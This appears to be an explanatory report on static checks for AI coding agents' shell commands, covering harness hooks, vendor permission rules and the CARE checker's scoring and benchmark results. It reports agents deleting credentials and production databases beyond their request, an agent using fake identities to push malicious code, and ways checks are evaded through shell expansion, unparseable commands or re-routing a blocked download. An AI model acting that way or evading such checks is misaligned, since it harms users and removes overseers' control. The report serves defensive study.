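# Static analysis as a check on the commands and code of AI coding agents

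## What is a static check on a coding agent, and where does it act?

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, writes code and runs commands in a loop until it finishes a task. Two well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Coding agents often run on a developer's own computer, where they can access the developer's files, network connection and stored passwords, and often nobody reads each command before it runs. A static check is one safeguard against the accidents this can cause. It is an ordinary program that examines a command or a piece of code without running it, then allows it, blocks it or passes the decision to someone else. Programmers call this kind of examination static analysis, and they used it to find faults in human-written programs decades before coding agents existed.

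### One step of an agent

A language model only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, acts on that text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in the version of Codex that runs in a terminal. The harness puts the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as running `ls` to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

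Because every command passes through the harness, the harness can refuse to run it. In the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic gives an example built on a "hook", a script that the harness starts at a fixed point in the session:

1. The model asks to run `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes the folder `/tmp/build` and everything inside it without asking for confirmation.
2. Before the command reaches the shell, the harness sends it to a short script that the user has installed.
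3. The script searches the command for the text `rm -rf`, finds it and returns a decision to deny.
4. The harness cancels the call and shows the model the reason. The model carries on from there.

If the script had found nothing, the command would still have had to pass the harness's normal permission rules. The check is very crude because it only matches text. It blocks the deletion of `/tmp/build` even though, judging by its name, the directory holds temporary files that a developer would be happy to lose. More careful checkers parse the command and look at which files it touches, but they act at the same point in the loop.

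An agent can continue its task after a refusal. Claude Code also has an "auto mode", in which a second model makes the decision instead of a script. When that model blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal as the result of its tool call, with an instruction to find a safer route and not to work around the block. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the harness stops the agent and asks a person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If no person is available, it ends the process. A mistaken refusal therefore usually leads to one retry, so a check can be stricter than it could if every block halted the work.

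### Why one line of text can do so much

The shell is the program that receives a typed command and starts other programs to carry it out. GNU's *What is a shell?*, a chapter of the Bash manual, describes it as both a command interpreter and a programming language, and says that at its base it is "a macro processor that executes commands". The shell first expands the text, for example by replacing a variable's name with its value, and then executes the result, so the line that runs can differ from the line the model wrote.

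One line can also hold several commands. OpenAI's *Rules*, the documentation for a static command check in Codex, gives the example `git add . && rm -rf /`. The first command harmlessly marks changed files for saving in the project's history, but the second instructs the machine to delete everything on it. A check that matched only the opening words would let both through. Codex splits simple chains like this one, compares each command with its rules, and applies the strictest result, which can be to allow the command, prompt a person or forbid it.

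The shell runs an agent's commands with the user's own permissions, so if the user can delete a file, the agent's `rm` can too. A `curl` command can send the contents of a password file to any web address, and a `git push` can use credentials already on the laptop to overwrite work on a remote server. Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents involving agents. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches, which are separate lines of work on a shared copy of a project. Another agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter a live production database.

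*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a command checker of the same name, concludes that the critical boundary for these agents is the moment a command goes to the shell, rather than when the model generates text. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) similarly argues that a well-behaved model can still do damage if nothing around it limits its actions, and that an attacker who has taken control of a model gains nothing if the harness refuses the command.

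### Two things to inspect and two kinds of harm

A command checker evaluates a shell command before the shell receives it, so any delay holds up the agent. A code scanner looks for security weaknesses in program source, which the agent may have written minutes or months earlier. The scanner has more time, since a file does nothing until somebody runs it. Anthropic also shows hooks that check code. One starts a linter (a simple analyzer that matches code against rules) whenever the agent writes or edits a file, and another passes each edited file to a security scanner.

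The harms also differ in who suffers them and when. A bad command does its damage at once, usually to the developer or the developer's employer, while bad code may do no damage for a long time. For example, an agent might write a login page that puts whatever a visitor types straight into a database query. The page works, so the developer ships it, and a year later a stranger uses the flaw to read the customer records.

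Command checkers mostly deal with immediate damage and code scanners with later weaknesses, but the two overlap. An agent can write a dangerous deletion into a script and run it with `python cleanup.py`, and a checker that reads only the command will miss the deletion. A command that installs an outdated package may break nothing today but leave a known flaw in the finished product. Research attention is uneven. Rashidi sorted 39 papers on the execution security of AI agents into 17 categories and placed only one under static analysis of agent-generated code, against six under access control.

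### Where the danger comes from

Anthropic's account of auto mode lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The simplest is an honest error, where the agent mistakes a shared resource for a test copy, or somebody else's branch for its own, and misjudges how far the effects will reach.

An agent can also understand the task correctly but do more than the user asked. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines this as an action that the prompt did not authorize, explicitly or implicitly, and that either changes something or reads from a sensitive location. In one test, the user casually asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth, `.env.old`, is the only copy of the credentials for a live system. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest, but three of the four agents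 tested deleted the credentials.

Qu and colleagues ran about 7,500 such trials over 500 scenarios. When they removed the part of the prompt that stated what the agent was allowed to touch, the share of Claude Code's runs with an overeager action rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. With the same model, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, the rate varied by harness from 1.1% in OpenHands, which stops to ask before it continues, to 27.7%. They also cite two losses outside the laboratory. In 2025, an agent from the company Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records, and in 2026 an agent in the code editor Cursor erased the production database of the company PocketOS, along with the backup on the same volume.

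Prompt injection is a different problem because it involves an attacker, who plants instructions in a file, a web page or a tool's output. The agent reads them and follows them instead of the user's request. Liu and colleagues designed CARE mainly with attackers in mind, whereas Anthropic tuned its reviewer to overeager actions and honest mistakes, for which it had examples from its own testing.

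The remaining category is deliberate harm by the model, which Anthropic describes as an agent pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) encountered something close to it. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise, in ten of which agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented fake identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused the code, which would have harmed later users of the software. AISI had opened internet access and switched off some safety filters for the test, and it could not establish how far the agent believed the situation was real. The case also doesn't quite fit Anthropic's description, because the agent was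 still trying to solve the exercise AISI had set.

Overeager actions are hard for a static check to catch, because what makes them wrong is often missing from the command. CARE receives the text of the command, the locations of the project and home folders, and some information about files, but not the user's request or the conversation. It can't tell whether the user asked for `rm .env.old` or the agent chose to run it as part of a tidy-up, where deleting the file would be a disaster. The most a command checker can do is apply a general policy, such as treating any command that touches a credentials file as suspicious. Anthropic's argument that the defence is to block the action, whatever the cause, is therefore only partly true for static checks.

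### The alternatives

Developers have three other main ways to control an agent's actions. A sandbox uses the operating system or a virtual machine to limit what a running program can access. With human approval, the agent pauses until a person accepts or refuses the proposed action. A model reviewer is a second language model that evaluates the action, usually with the user's request as context. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces that a model reviewer has replaced approval prompts as the default on most of the company's plans.

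Static checks can work together with a sandbox and a model reviewer. OpenAI (2026) describes how its own staff run Codex inside a sandbox that limits where it can write and which network addresses it can reach. When Codex asks to go beyond those limits, a model reviews the request and approves it if the risk is low, so people are interrupted less often. Static rules let common harmless commands run outside the sandbox and can block dangerous ones. Liu and colleagues also present CARE as an addition to a sandbox, and assume that the operating system separately enforces its usual protections.

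### From lint to the code scanner

Static analysis takes much of its vocabulary, and some of its lasting problems, from lint, a program Stephen Johnson wrote at Bell Laboratories in the 1970s to check C programs. In *What sparked lint?*, Johnson (2017) recalls that his colleague Barbara Ryder had already written a program that flagged FORTRAN code likely to fail on some of the six major compilers of the day. In C, a programmer could change a function, overlook one of the places that called it, and get a crash. Lint printed a line for every function call and definition, sorted the lines, and reported any that disagreed. Its name came from the lint trap in a clothes dryer, which Johnson was cleaning out at the time.

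By the time Johnson (1978) described it in *Lint, a C Program Checker*, lint also reported unused variables, statements that could never run, and legal but suspicious expressions. The compiler had to be fast, so Johnson kept lint separate, which let it check the whole program more slowly. Johnson notes that whether a program ever calls a certain function may depend on its input, and that no algorithm can settle such questions in every case. As a practical guess, lint therefore treated any function mentioned in the code as one that could be called.

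Linters now exist for most programming languages. Code scanners such as Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL use the same kind of static analysis to look for security flaws, and a command checker applies it to a shell command.

### How to score a check

Johnson also warned that messages of the form "this might be a bug" are easy to produce, and that they lose their credibility if too few of them point to real bugs. Putting numbers on that warning takes a handful of measures. Suppose an agent proposes 100 commands, of which 10 are truly dangerous, and a checker flags 17 of them. (The figures are invented.)

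| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Passed | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

- Prevalence is the share of all commands that are dangerous: 10/100, or 10%.
- Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of dangerous commands that the checker flags: 8/10, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless commands that it flags: 9/90, or 10%.
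- Precision is the share of flagged commands that are dangerous: 8/17, or about 47%.

Researchers often combine precision and recall into one number, F1, their harmonic mean: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Here F1 is about 59%.

An analysis is sound if it never passes an item that has the fault it checks for. This checker passed two dangerous commands, so it is not sound. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a checker that rejects every command is sound but has a false-positive rate of 100%. Soundness also depends on which fault is being checked for. A checker could be sound for "deletes files outside the project folder" and still miss every command that leaks a password.

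Precision depends heavily on prevalence, the share of commands that are dangerous. Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same. Out of 10,000 commands, the checker flags 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and 999 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Precision drops from 47% to under 1%. F1 also falls, so a score from a test set in which half the commands are dangerous is a poor guide to how many false alarms a developer will face in ordinary work.

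## How is a shell command judged without running it?

The simplest command checker uses a denylist, a list of commands that the harness always refuses. The checker compares the text the model wrote with each entry. Google's *Policy engine*, part of the documentation for its terminal agent Gemini CLI, gives a five-line example. The rule names the shell tool, gives the prefix `rm -rf` and sets the decision to "deny". With this rule in place, the harness refuses to run `rm -rf /`.

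A filter that matches text can block harmless commands and miss destructive ones. The command `git commit -m "Remove the rm -rf step"` only records a change with a message, but a filter that searches the whole line for `rm -rf` would block it. A filter that checks only the start of the line avoids that mistake but misses the deletion in a chain such as `git add . && rm -rf /`. Most programs also accept the same options in several spellings and orders, and many programs besides `rm` can destroy a file.

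A longer list would help a little with those problems, but not with the shell's expansion of the text, which happens after the check. The shell fills in variables, removes quotation marks, replaces a wildcard such as `*.tmp` with the names of matching files, and can insert the output of one command into another. Suppose an agent writes `rm -r "$BUILD_DIR"/*` to empty a build folder, but nobody has set `BUILD_DIR`. After the filter approves the command, the shell replaces the variable with nothing and the command becomes `rm -r /*`, which deletes every file the user has permission to delete.

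The mismatch in that example is accidental, but an attacker can create the same kind on purpose. Liu and colleagues cite a vulnerability, recorded in 2025, in Claude Code's check for read-only commands. In versions before 1.0.93, the check misread certain commands, so a harmful one could pass as harmless.

A better checker parses the line as the shell would, but it has to follow the right shell's syntax, which differs among the several shells in common use. The agents in Microsoft's code editor VS Code, for example, use the grammar of the bash shell to parse commands meant for two others, zsh and fish. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* warns that this can miss differences in syntax.

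### Parsers and ShellCheck

A parser turns a line of text into a syntax tree that shows which words are commands, which are arguments and how the commands connect. The tree for the `git commit` example contains one command, `git`, with `rm -rf` inside one of its arguments. The tree for `git add . && rm -rf /` contains two commands, `git` and `rm`. CARE uses bashlex, an open-source parser for bash. Codex and VS Code use tree-sitter, a parsing toolkit with grammars for many languages.

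A syntax tree shows how a command is built, but not whether it should run. ShellCheck, a popular static analyzer for shell scripts, doesn't decide this either. It looks for scripting errors, such as an unquoted variable that will break when a file name contains a space. The command `rm -rf ~/thesis` deletes the thesis but contains no scripting error. ShellCheck might also give several warnings about a sloppy but harmless loop that prints file names.

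The two questions sometimes overlap. ShellCheck warns about the `BUILD_DIR` deletion above because an empty variable in that position is a well-known scripting error. Still, Liu and colleagues argue that turning ShellCheck or bashlex into a gate would require adding a policy on what may run, a record of where each rule came from, and a way to withhold judgment on commands that have both innocent and harmful uses. CARE is their attempt to supply all three.

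### How CARE prepares a command

CARE starts by rewriting the command into a plainer form. It strips outer layers that only launch another command, resolves quotation marks and escape characters, decodes some encoded text and undoes simple disguises. It does this in a single pass with fixed rules, without starting any other program. It keeps the original text alongside the plain version so later steps can match against either.

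Liu and colleagues describe this as bounded normalization and don't claim to recover the full meaning of a command. It would be hard for static analysis to do much more, because a command can contain the output of another command, and the only general way to find out that output is to run the inner command.

Next, bashlex parses the plain version into a syntax tree. In a side test with 65 dangerous bash commands, it could not parse 11%. If parsing fails and the command still contains a high-risk word, CARE refuses it, because otherwise anyone could get past the checker by writing a command the parser can't handle.

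### Four scores

CARE then gives the command four scores between 0 and 1. They cover what the command does, which paths it touches, which known attack patterns it matches and how it is built.

The action score depends mainly on the program's name. CARE lists about 250 names in nine risk classes, each with a base score. Programs that only read, such as `ls` and `cat`, score 0. Copying or moving a file scores 0.15, fetching something from the network with `curl` 0.40, and starting another shell 0.60. `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights, scores 0.75, and `shred`, which overwrites a file so that nobody can recover it, scores 1.00. Risky options add to the base score, up to a maximum of 1. A program that isn't on the list gets 0.35.

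The path score depends on which files a command touches and whether it reads or writes them. For example, `/etc/profile` is a system file with settings that the shell loads when a user logs in. Reading a system file like this, as `cat /etc/profile` does, scores only 0.10. Adding a line to it scores 0.70, because the addition will run at later logins. Without this distinction, a checker would either block a lot of routine diagnosis or let an agent alter the system. For files that hold secrets, reading scores as high as writing because a leak is harmful in itself. Both score 0.85 for `~/.aws/credentials`, where developers often keep the keys to a cloud account. Files in the project folder and temporary folders score 0. If a command names several paths, the most sensitive one sets the score.

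For the pattern score, CARE compares the command with 139 rules. Of these, 92 come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and 31 from GTFOBins, a public list of ordinary Unix programs that people can misuse to get around security restrictions. Liu and colleagues wrote the other 16 themselves. Each rule has a confidence value, which CARE multiplies by 1.00 for MITRE rules, 0.85 for GTFOBins rules and 0.60 for the hand-written ones. The highest result becomes the score, so a hand-written rule can score at most 0.60.

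The structure score comes from the syntax tree. An ordinary pipe, which passes one program's output to another, scores 0.05. A pipe that feeds text into a shell or another interpreter scores 1.00, because the interpreter will execute whatever arrives. Inserting one command's output into another command scores 0.30, or 0.60 if the commands are nested. Again, CARE takes the highest value that applies.

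### Adding the scores

CARE combines the four scores in a weighted sum:

score = 0.3 × action + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure

CARE allows a command if its total is below 0.15, issues a warning from 0.15 up to 0.35, and denies the command at 0.35 or above. For `cat /etc/profile`, the total is 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03, so CARE allows it. Adding a line to the same file scores 0.70 for the action and 0.70 for the path, which brings the total to 0.42 even if no pattern matches, so CARE denies it.

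Liu and colleagues publish three full traces:

| Command | Action | Path | Pattern | Structure | Sum | Provisional decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrange for a script to run when the shell exits | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | Warn |
| Copy a build folder to another machine with `rsync` | 0.40 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.345 | Warn |
| Delete the system logs, in disguised form | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.975 | Deny |

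The command in the top row comes from a public collection of attack tests. It is a way to keep access to a machine after breaking in, and it should be blocked. Starting a second shell triggers the action score, but the command triggers no other score, so the total is 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.18, just enough for a warning.

Each of the three main scores adds at most 0.3 × 1.00 = 0.30 to the sum, and structure adds at most 0.10. The sum must reach 0.35 for a denial, so at least two signals must combine. This keeps the sum from denying harmless commands that look alarming in only one respect. But `shred report.pdf`, which permanently destroys a file, gets only a warning from the sum if the file is in the project folder and no pattern matches.

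A program that isn't on CARE's list adds only 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105 to the score, so it runs unless something else about the command raises the score. An allowlist would instead block any program that nobody had approved.

Liu and colleagues call the sum an auditable heuristic. It isn't a probability, so a score of 0.18 doesn't mean an 18% chance of harm. They tuned the weights and thresholds on a separate set of commands and then kept them fixed. They also offer two other settings. The strict setting warns at 0.10 and denies at 0.20, so a single strong signal is enough for a denial. The "auto" setting warns at 0.20 and denies at 0.50, so the attack in the top row of the table, which scores 0.18, would run without a warning.

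### Rules that settle a warning

A warning doesn't go straight to a model. CARE first applies three rules, and if any of them holds, it denies the command:

- A pattern from one of the two public catalogues matches, with a weighted confidence of at least 0.80.
- The action score is at least 0.70 and the action belongs to a high-risk class, such as destroying data or gaining extra privileges.
- The command writes to a protected system path, or touches a file that holds secrets in any way.

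These rules catch dangerous commands whose total score is too low for denial. `shred report.pdf` scores only 0.30 in total, but its action score of 1.00 triggers the second rule. `cat ~/.aws/credentials` scores only 0.255 if no pattern matches, but the path rule denies it. The rules can also be too broad. If the published scores are taken at face value, CARE denies any command that begins with `sudo`, including one that installs an ordinary package, because the base score of 0.75 already exceeds the limit.

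In the main test of 549 commands, the static part of CARE flagged 173. It denied 56 of these at once and marked the other 117 as warnings. The three rules then denied 94 of the warnings, so only 23 commands went to a model reviewer. When Liu and colleagues switched off the path rule, 88 commands went to the reviewer.

The model reviewer receives the command, its sum, the names of the signals that fired and the identifiers of the matching rules. It is instructed to answer "dangerous" when in doubt. It refused 20 of the 23 commands, including the one that would run a script when the shell exits. The three it allowed were all `rsync` copies between machines. The `rsync` command in the table, a routine deployment, had a sum of 0.345, which is 0.005 below the threshold at which CARE would have blocked it without asking the model.

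CARE can also run without a model. It then blocks every command that triggers a warning, so only the 0.15 threshold matters. With or without a model, CARE stores the scores and the plain version of the command with each decision, so a developer can later work out why it blocked a command.

### Allow, ask and deny in current agents

In Claude Code, Codex and VS Code, the harness compares a command with permission rules written by the vendor, the user or the user's employer. The rules assign no scores. They determine whether the harness runs the command, asks a person or refuses. The main difficulty is deciding which part of a command each rule applies to.

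In Claude Code, a rule such as `Bash(git log *)` covers every command that starts with `git log`. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A specific rule has no priority over a general one, so if a company denies `Bash(aws *)`, which covers all use of Amazon's cloud command-line tool, a developer can't restore the harmless `aws s3 ls` with an allow rule.

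Claude Code splits a chain of commands into its parts before comparing them with its permission rules. The whole line runs without a prompt only if every part is allowed, and a single part that matches a deny rule blocks the line, even if that part is inside a loop. Claude Code also removes some common wrappers, so a rule for `npm test` still applies to `timeout 30 npm test`, which runs the same tests with a time limit. If a command begins by setting a variable, a deny rule still applies to what follows, but an allow rule applies only if the variable is on a short list of safe ones.

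Anthropic maintains a built-in set of read-only commands, including `ls`, `cat` and `grep`, that Claude Code normally runs without a rule or a prompt. The exceptions show how many details of the shell a checker has to account for. Claude Code normally lets `ls *.ts` run, but `find`, `sort` and `git` trigger a prompt when used with an unquoted wildcard, because the shell might expand it into something that the program treats as an option. Changing to another folder and then running `git` there also triggers a prompt, because a folder can contain scripts that `git` runs automatically. If a command writes its output to a file, Claude Code checks that file separately, so permission to run `git commit` doesn't include permission to overwrite a file with its output. Claude Code also asks for approval if it can't fully parse a command or if the command is longer than 10,000 characters.

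Codex compares its rules with a list of the command's words rather than with the raw text. A rule matches a command that begins with the rule's words in the same order. In OpenAI's example, a rule for `gh pr view`, which displays a proposed code change on GitHub, does not match `gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888` because the `--repo` option comes between `pr` and `view`. A rule's author can list examples that should and shouldn't match, and Codex tests them when it loads the rule, which catches some mistakes before the rule is used.

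Codex also does less than Claude Code to take complicated commands apart. It splits a chain of commands only if every part consists of plain words. If the line contains a variable, a wildcard, a loop or a redirection of output to a file, Codex treats the entire script as one command and applies its rules to the whole script. A script therefore can't gain automatic permission just because it contains an approved command. But rules for individual commands inside the script no longer apply, so Codex depends on its sandbox and on approval prompts to contain it. This approach suits commands such as `kubectl get`, `kubectl describe` and `kubectl logs`, which report on a cluster of servers without changing it. OpenAI's internal rules let its engineers' agents run all three.

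VS Code lets common read-only commands run and asks about risky ones such as `rm`. A user can mark a command as true, which approves it automatically, or false, which requires a person to approve it rather than blocking it. A chain of commands runs without a prompt only if every part matches a true rule and none matches a false one. In sessions that use Microsoft's Copilot agent, the software can approve read-only or sandboxed commands before it consults these rules, so a user who sets `cat` to false might never see a prompt.

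GitHub's Copilot command-line agent can be set to allow every `git` command except `git push`, and its deny rules apply even when the user has allowed everything. Docker sorts commands into safe, destructive and unknown. It never counts a chain of commands as safe, even if each part would be safe alone. This is easier to get right than splitting the chain and judging each part, but it must produce more prompts, since agents chain commands all the time. Docker also classes ordinary builds and tests as unknown.

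Most of these designs withhold automatic permission when the checker can't determine whether a command is safe. They aren't guaranteed to recognize every dangerous command. Anthropic says that a deny or ask rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Microsoft calls automatic approval in the terminal "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". Both companies tell users who need firm limits to turn on a sandbox.

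### Calling an outside analyzer

Rules of this kind match a command's words. A developer who wants to match its structure instead can use Claude Code's hooks, which send the command to a script that can pass it to any analyzer. A hook can deny the command, allow it, ask the user or defer the decision to other software. If several hooks disagree, a denial takes precedence, and a hook's approval can't override a deny rule in the settings.

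*Practical Agentic Software Supply Chain Security* (Monperrus, 2026) uses a hook to stop commands that download a script and feed it directly to a shell. Many installation guides tell the reader to run such a command, for example `curl https://example.com/install.sh | bash`. The script is never saved as a file, so nobody gets a chance to read it before it runs. An agent setting up a project may follow such a guide exactly, even if an attacker wrote it.

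A text search for `| bash` is a poor way to catch this, Monperrus argues, so the design relies on Semgrep, a code scanner that uses tree-sitter to build a syntax tree. It works as follows:

1. The hook writes the agent's command to a temporary file as if it were a short shell script.
2. Semgrep parses the file and looks for a pipe with `curl` or `wget` on the left and one of ten named shells on the right. The web address and the options don't matter.
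3. If Semgrep finds a match, the hook tells Claude Code to block the command, and gives the reason: the agent should download the script, inspect it and then run it.

Monperrus tried the hook on seven commands. It blocked all five that piped a download into a shell and allowed the other two, a download to a file and `echo hello`. This confirms that the parts work together, but it doesn't show how often the hook would fail in practice, because Monperrus chose the commands to fit the rule.

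If a hook crashes or times out, Claude Code by default lets the action continue to the normal permission rules. Even a typo in the script's path disables the check and produces only an error notice. Users can now choose a setting that blocks the action whenever the hook fails, but Monperrus's hook doesn't use it. Its script blocks every command if Semgrep isn't installed, because it treats the missing program as a match, but if Semgrep exceeds the hook's 15-second limit, Claude Code abandons the check and applies the normal permission rules.

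Even when the hook works as intended, the agent can follow its advice, save the script to a file and run it with a second command, and the hook allows both steps. Monperrus considers this a modest improvement because the developer and the agent can read the file before anything runs, but he says it gives no guarantee. The downloaded script is no more trustworthy than before, and the hook doesn't check that anyone has read it.

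## How many dangerous commands do the checkers catch?

CARE caught about three-quarters of the dangerous commands in its main test and blocked very few of the harmless ones. With commands from other sources, it missed more than 40% of the dangerous ones in two of three collections, and its false alarms rose several-fold.

### The main test

Liu and colleagues gathered 1,862 shell commands, mostly from public collections. They used 1,313 to tune CARE and kept 549 for the test, of which 220 were dangerous and 329 safe. Collections like these contain many near-copies, such as the same command with a different file name. If one copy is used for tuning and another for testing, the test can overstate how well a checker handles new commands. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues put all commands from the same template in the same set.

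Of the dangerous commands, 137 came from Atomic Red Team, a public library of small tests that imitate attackers' techniques. Another 71 came from *RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of risky code for agents, and the other 12 were well-known attacks that Liu and colleagues added by hand. Of the safe commands, 299 came from NL2Bash, which pairs English descriptions with shell commands, and 30 were common developer commands, such as installing a project's packages. A command counts as dangerous because of its source, and people don't always agree about what is risky.

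The comparison covered twelve methods, including no guard and two versions of CARE. The static version blocks every command that triggers a warning, while the full version includes a model reviewer. The table shows five of the twelve methods.

| Check | Recall | False-positive rate | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text filter with 22 rules | 17.27% | 0% | 0.01 ms |
| CARE, static version | 75.91% | 1.82% | 0.34 ms |
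| CARE with model reviewer | 75.91% | 0.91% | 2.32 ms |
| Qwen3-Coder judging every command | 67.27% | 11.25% | 45.90 ms |
| Granite Guardian | 82.27% | 45.90% | 17.25 ms |

Both versions of CARE caught 167 of the 220 dangerous commands. The static version blocked six safe commands and the full version blocked three, a difference that could be due to chance. The text filter blocked no safe commands but caught only 38 dangerous ones. The best of the other static methods, a reconstruction of a four-layer checker designed for the agent OpenClaw, caught 126 dangerous commands and blocked one safe command.

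Granite Guardian, a small safety model from IBM, caught more dangerous commands than any other method, but it also blocked 151 of the 329 safe ones, which would make an agent almost unusable. Granite Guardian and Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so these results are a poor guide to how well the reviewers that Anthropic and OpenAI now use work. Liu and colleagues also didn't test the permission rules in Claude Code, Codex or VS Code.

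The delay for full CARE varies widely around its average. The median is only 0.24 ms because most commands never reach the model, but the slowest 1% take more than 50 ms. Even these delays are short compared with the time an agent's own model needs to produce its next command.

CARE caught some kinds of dangerous commands much more often than others. It caught 35 of 38 commands aimed at passwords and other credentials, and 23 of 26 that destroyed data. It caught only 50 of 80 "workspace escapes", which are commands that reach beyond the project the agent is supposed to work on. Workspace escapes accounted for 30 of its 53 misses. The categories are approximate, since Liu and colleagues didn't verify each label carefully.

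One weakness of the main test is that CARE's rules and the test commands share a source. Most of CARE's pattern rules come from MITRE ATT&CK, and Atomic Red Team labels its tests with techniques from the same catalogue. Separating the templates removes near-copies, but not the similarity that comes from sharing a catalogue. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some overlap is possible, which is one reason they ran further tests on other collections.

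### Which parts of CARE matter most

Liu and colleagues removed one part of the static version at a time and reran the main test to measure each part's contribution. Without the action score, which depends on what a command does, F1 fell by 26.68 percentage points and recall dropped from 75.91% to 42.27%. F1 fell by 16.95 points without the path score, 9.50 without the patterns, and only 1.79 without the analysis of syntax structure.

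Some of these losses may occur because CARE adds its scores together, so removing one lowers the total and fewer commands reach the thresholds unless those are lowered too. But removing the action or path score caused a larger loss than removing the pattern score, although all three have the same maximum weight. What a program does and which files it touches therefore seem to be better guides to danger than a match with a known attack.

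Syntax structure has a small effect partly because of how CARE is designed. Structure adds too little to the total score to trigger a warning alone, and many of the pattern rules also cover the most alarming structure, a download piped straight into a shell. Liu and colleagues argue that CARE still needs a parser to separate the words of a complicated command correctly before scoring them.

The 16 pattern rules that Liu and colleagues wrote by hand were about as useful as the 92 from MITRE. Removing the hand-written rules lowered F1 by 4.57 points, compared with 4.13 for the MITRE rules. Removing the MITRE rules also reduced false alarms from six to one. The 31 GTFOBins rules made almost no difference in this test.

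### The cost of catching more

The simplest way to catch more dangerous commands is to lower the threshold for a warning. Liu and colleagues tried several values with the static version:

| Warning threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 96.82% | 26.14% | 82.08% |
| 0.10 | 96.82% | 23.10% | 83.69% |
| 0.15 (default) | 75.91% | 1.82% | 84.99% |
| 0.20 | 65.00% | 1.82% | 77.51% |
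| 0.30 | 35.91% | 1.52% | 51.97% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 catches 46 more dangerous commands but blocks 70 more safe ones. In the published scores, an unlisted program adds 0.105 to the total and a network program such as `curl` adds 0.12, so with a threshold of 0.10 CARE flags them all and starts to behave like an allowlist. This probably explains why the change is so abrupt. No threshold can separate a harmless unlisted program from a dangerous one if both have the same score, so CARE would need more information about the programs to distinguish them.

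In this test, raising the threshold to 0.20 lowers recall by almost 11 points without changing the number of false alarms. One likely reason for the drop is that starting a second shell adds 0.18 to the score, so some attacks that do this no longer trigger a warning.

F1 is a poor guide to choosing between these settings. The scores at thresholds of 0.10 and 0.15 differ by only 1.3 points, but the lower threshold blocks 76 safe commands, compared with six at the higher one. The extra blocked commands matter even more in ordinary work, where dangerous commands are much rarer.

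### Unfamiliar commands

Liu and colleagues also tested CARE on three collections of dangerous commands that they hadn't used in the main test. They paired each with an equal number of safe commands. The results for the static version were:

| Collection | Dangerous commands | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTFOBins (misuse of ordinary programs) | 69 | 59% | 15.94% |
| Disguised commands | 250 | 92% | 13.20% |
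| Exploit-DB (published attacks on known flaws) | 123 | 56% | 8.94% |

The recall figures for GTFOBins and Exploit-DB are derived from the F1 scores and false-positive rates that Liu and colleagues published. The GTFOBins commands all use programs that Liu and colleagues held out when they wrote CARE's GTFOBins rules, so low recall on these commands suggests that the rules don't transfer well from one program to another. CARE did much better on the disguised commands, probably because its first step undoes simple disguises.

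On Exploit-DB, the 22-rule text filter beat CARE, catching 70% of the attacks with a false-positive rate of 1.63%. Liu and colleagues explain that published exploits often contain stock destructive phrases, which a text filter can find without interpreting the command. The same filter caught only 17% of the dangerous commands in the main test, so a checker's ranking can depend heavily on where the test commands come from.

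The false-positive rates are five to nine times higher than in the main test, but the safe commands were also harder to classify. Of the 547 in the pool, Liu and colleagues chose 170 because they contain alarming words but do nothing harmful, such as a command that finds and deletes temporary files. They also limited how often each program could appear among the rest, so less common programs make up a larger share than in everyday use. An agent's real false-positive rate could be closer to either test's, depending on the work it does. The samples are also small, with margins of error of up to 8.6 points for static CARE.

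### Attack commands written by a model

The tests so far only compared CARE's decisions with labels, but in a further test Liu and colleagues let the approved commands run. They used prompts from RedCode to request harmful actions from Qwen3-Coder, and collected 600 commands that it wrote in response. They ran each command in a container, an isolated environment on the same machine. A command counted as harmful if the guard allowed it and it ran successfully.

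With no guard, 449 of the 600 commands (74.83%) succeeded. The static version of CARE reduced this to 224 (37.33%), but adding the model reviewer raised the number to 315 (52.50%).

The reviewer could hardly have improved the figure, because it receives only commands that static CARE would block. It can release them, but it can't stop an attack that scored too low for a warning. In this test it released 92 commands, and 91 of them ran successfully. Every command came from a prompt asking for something harmful, so any release that ran counted against the reviewer.

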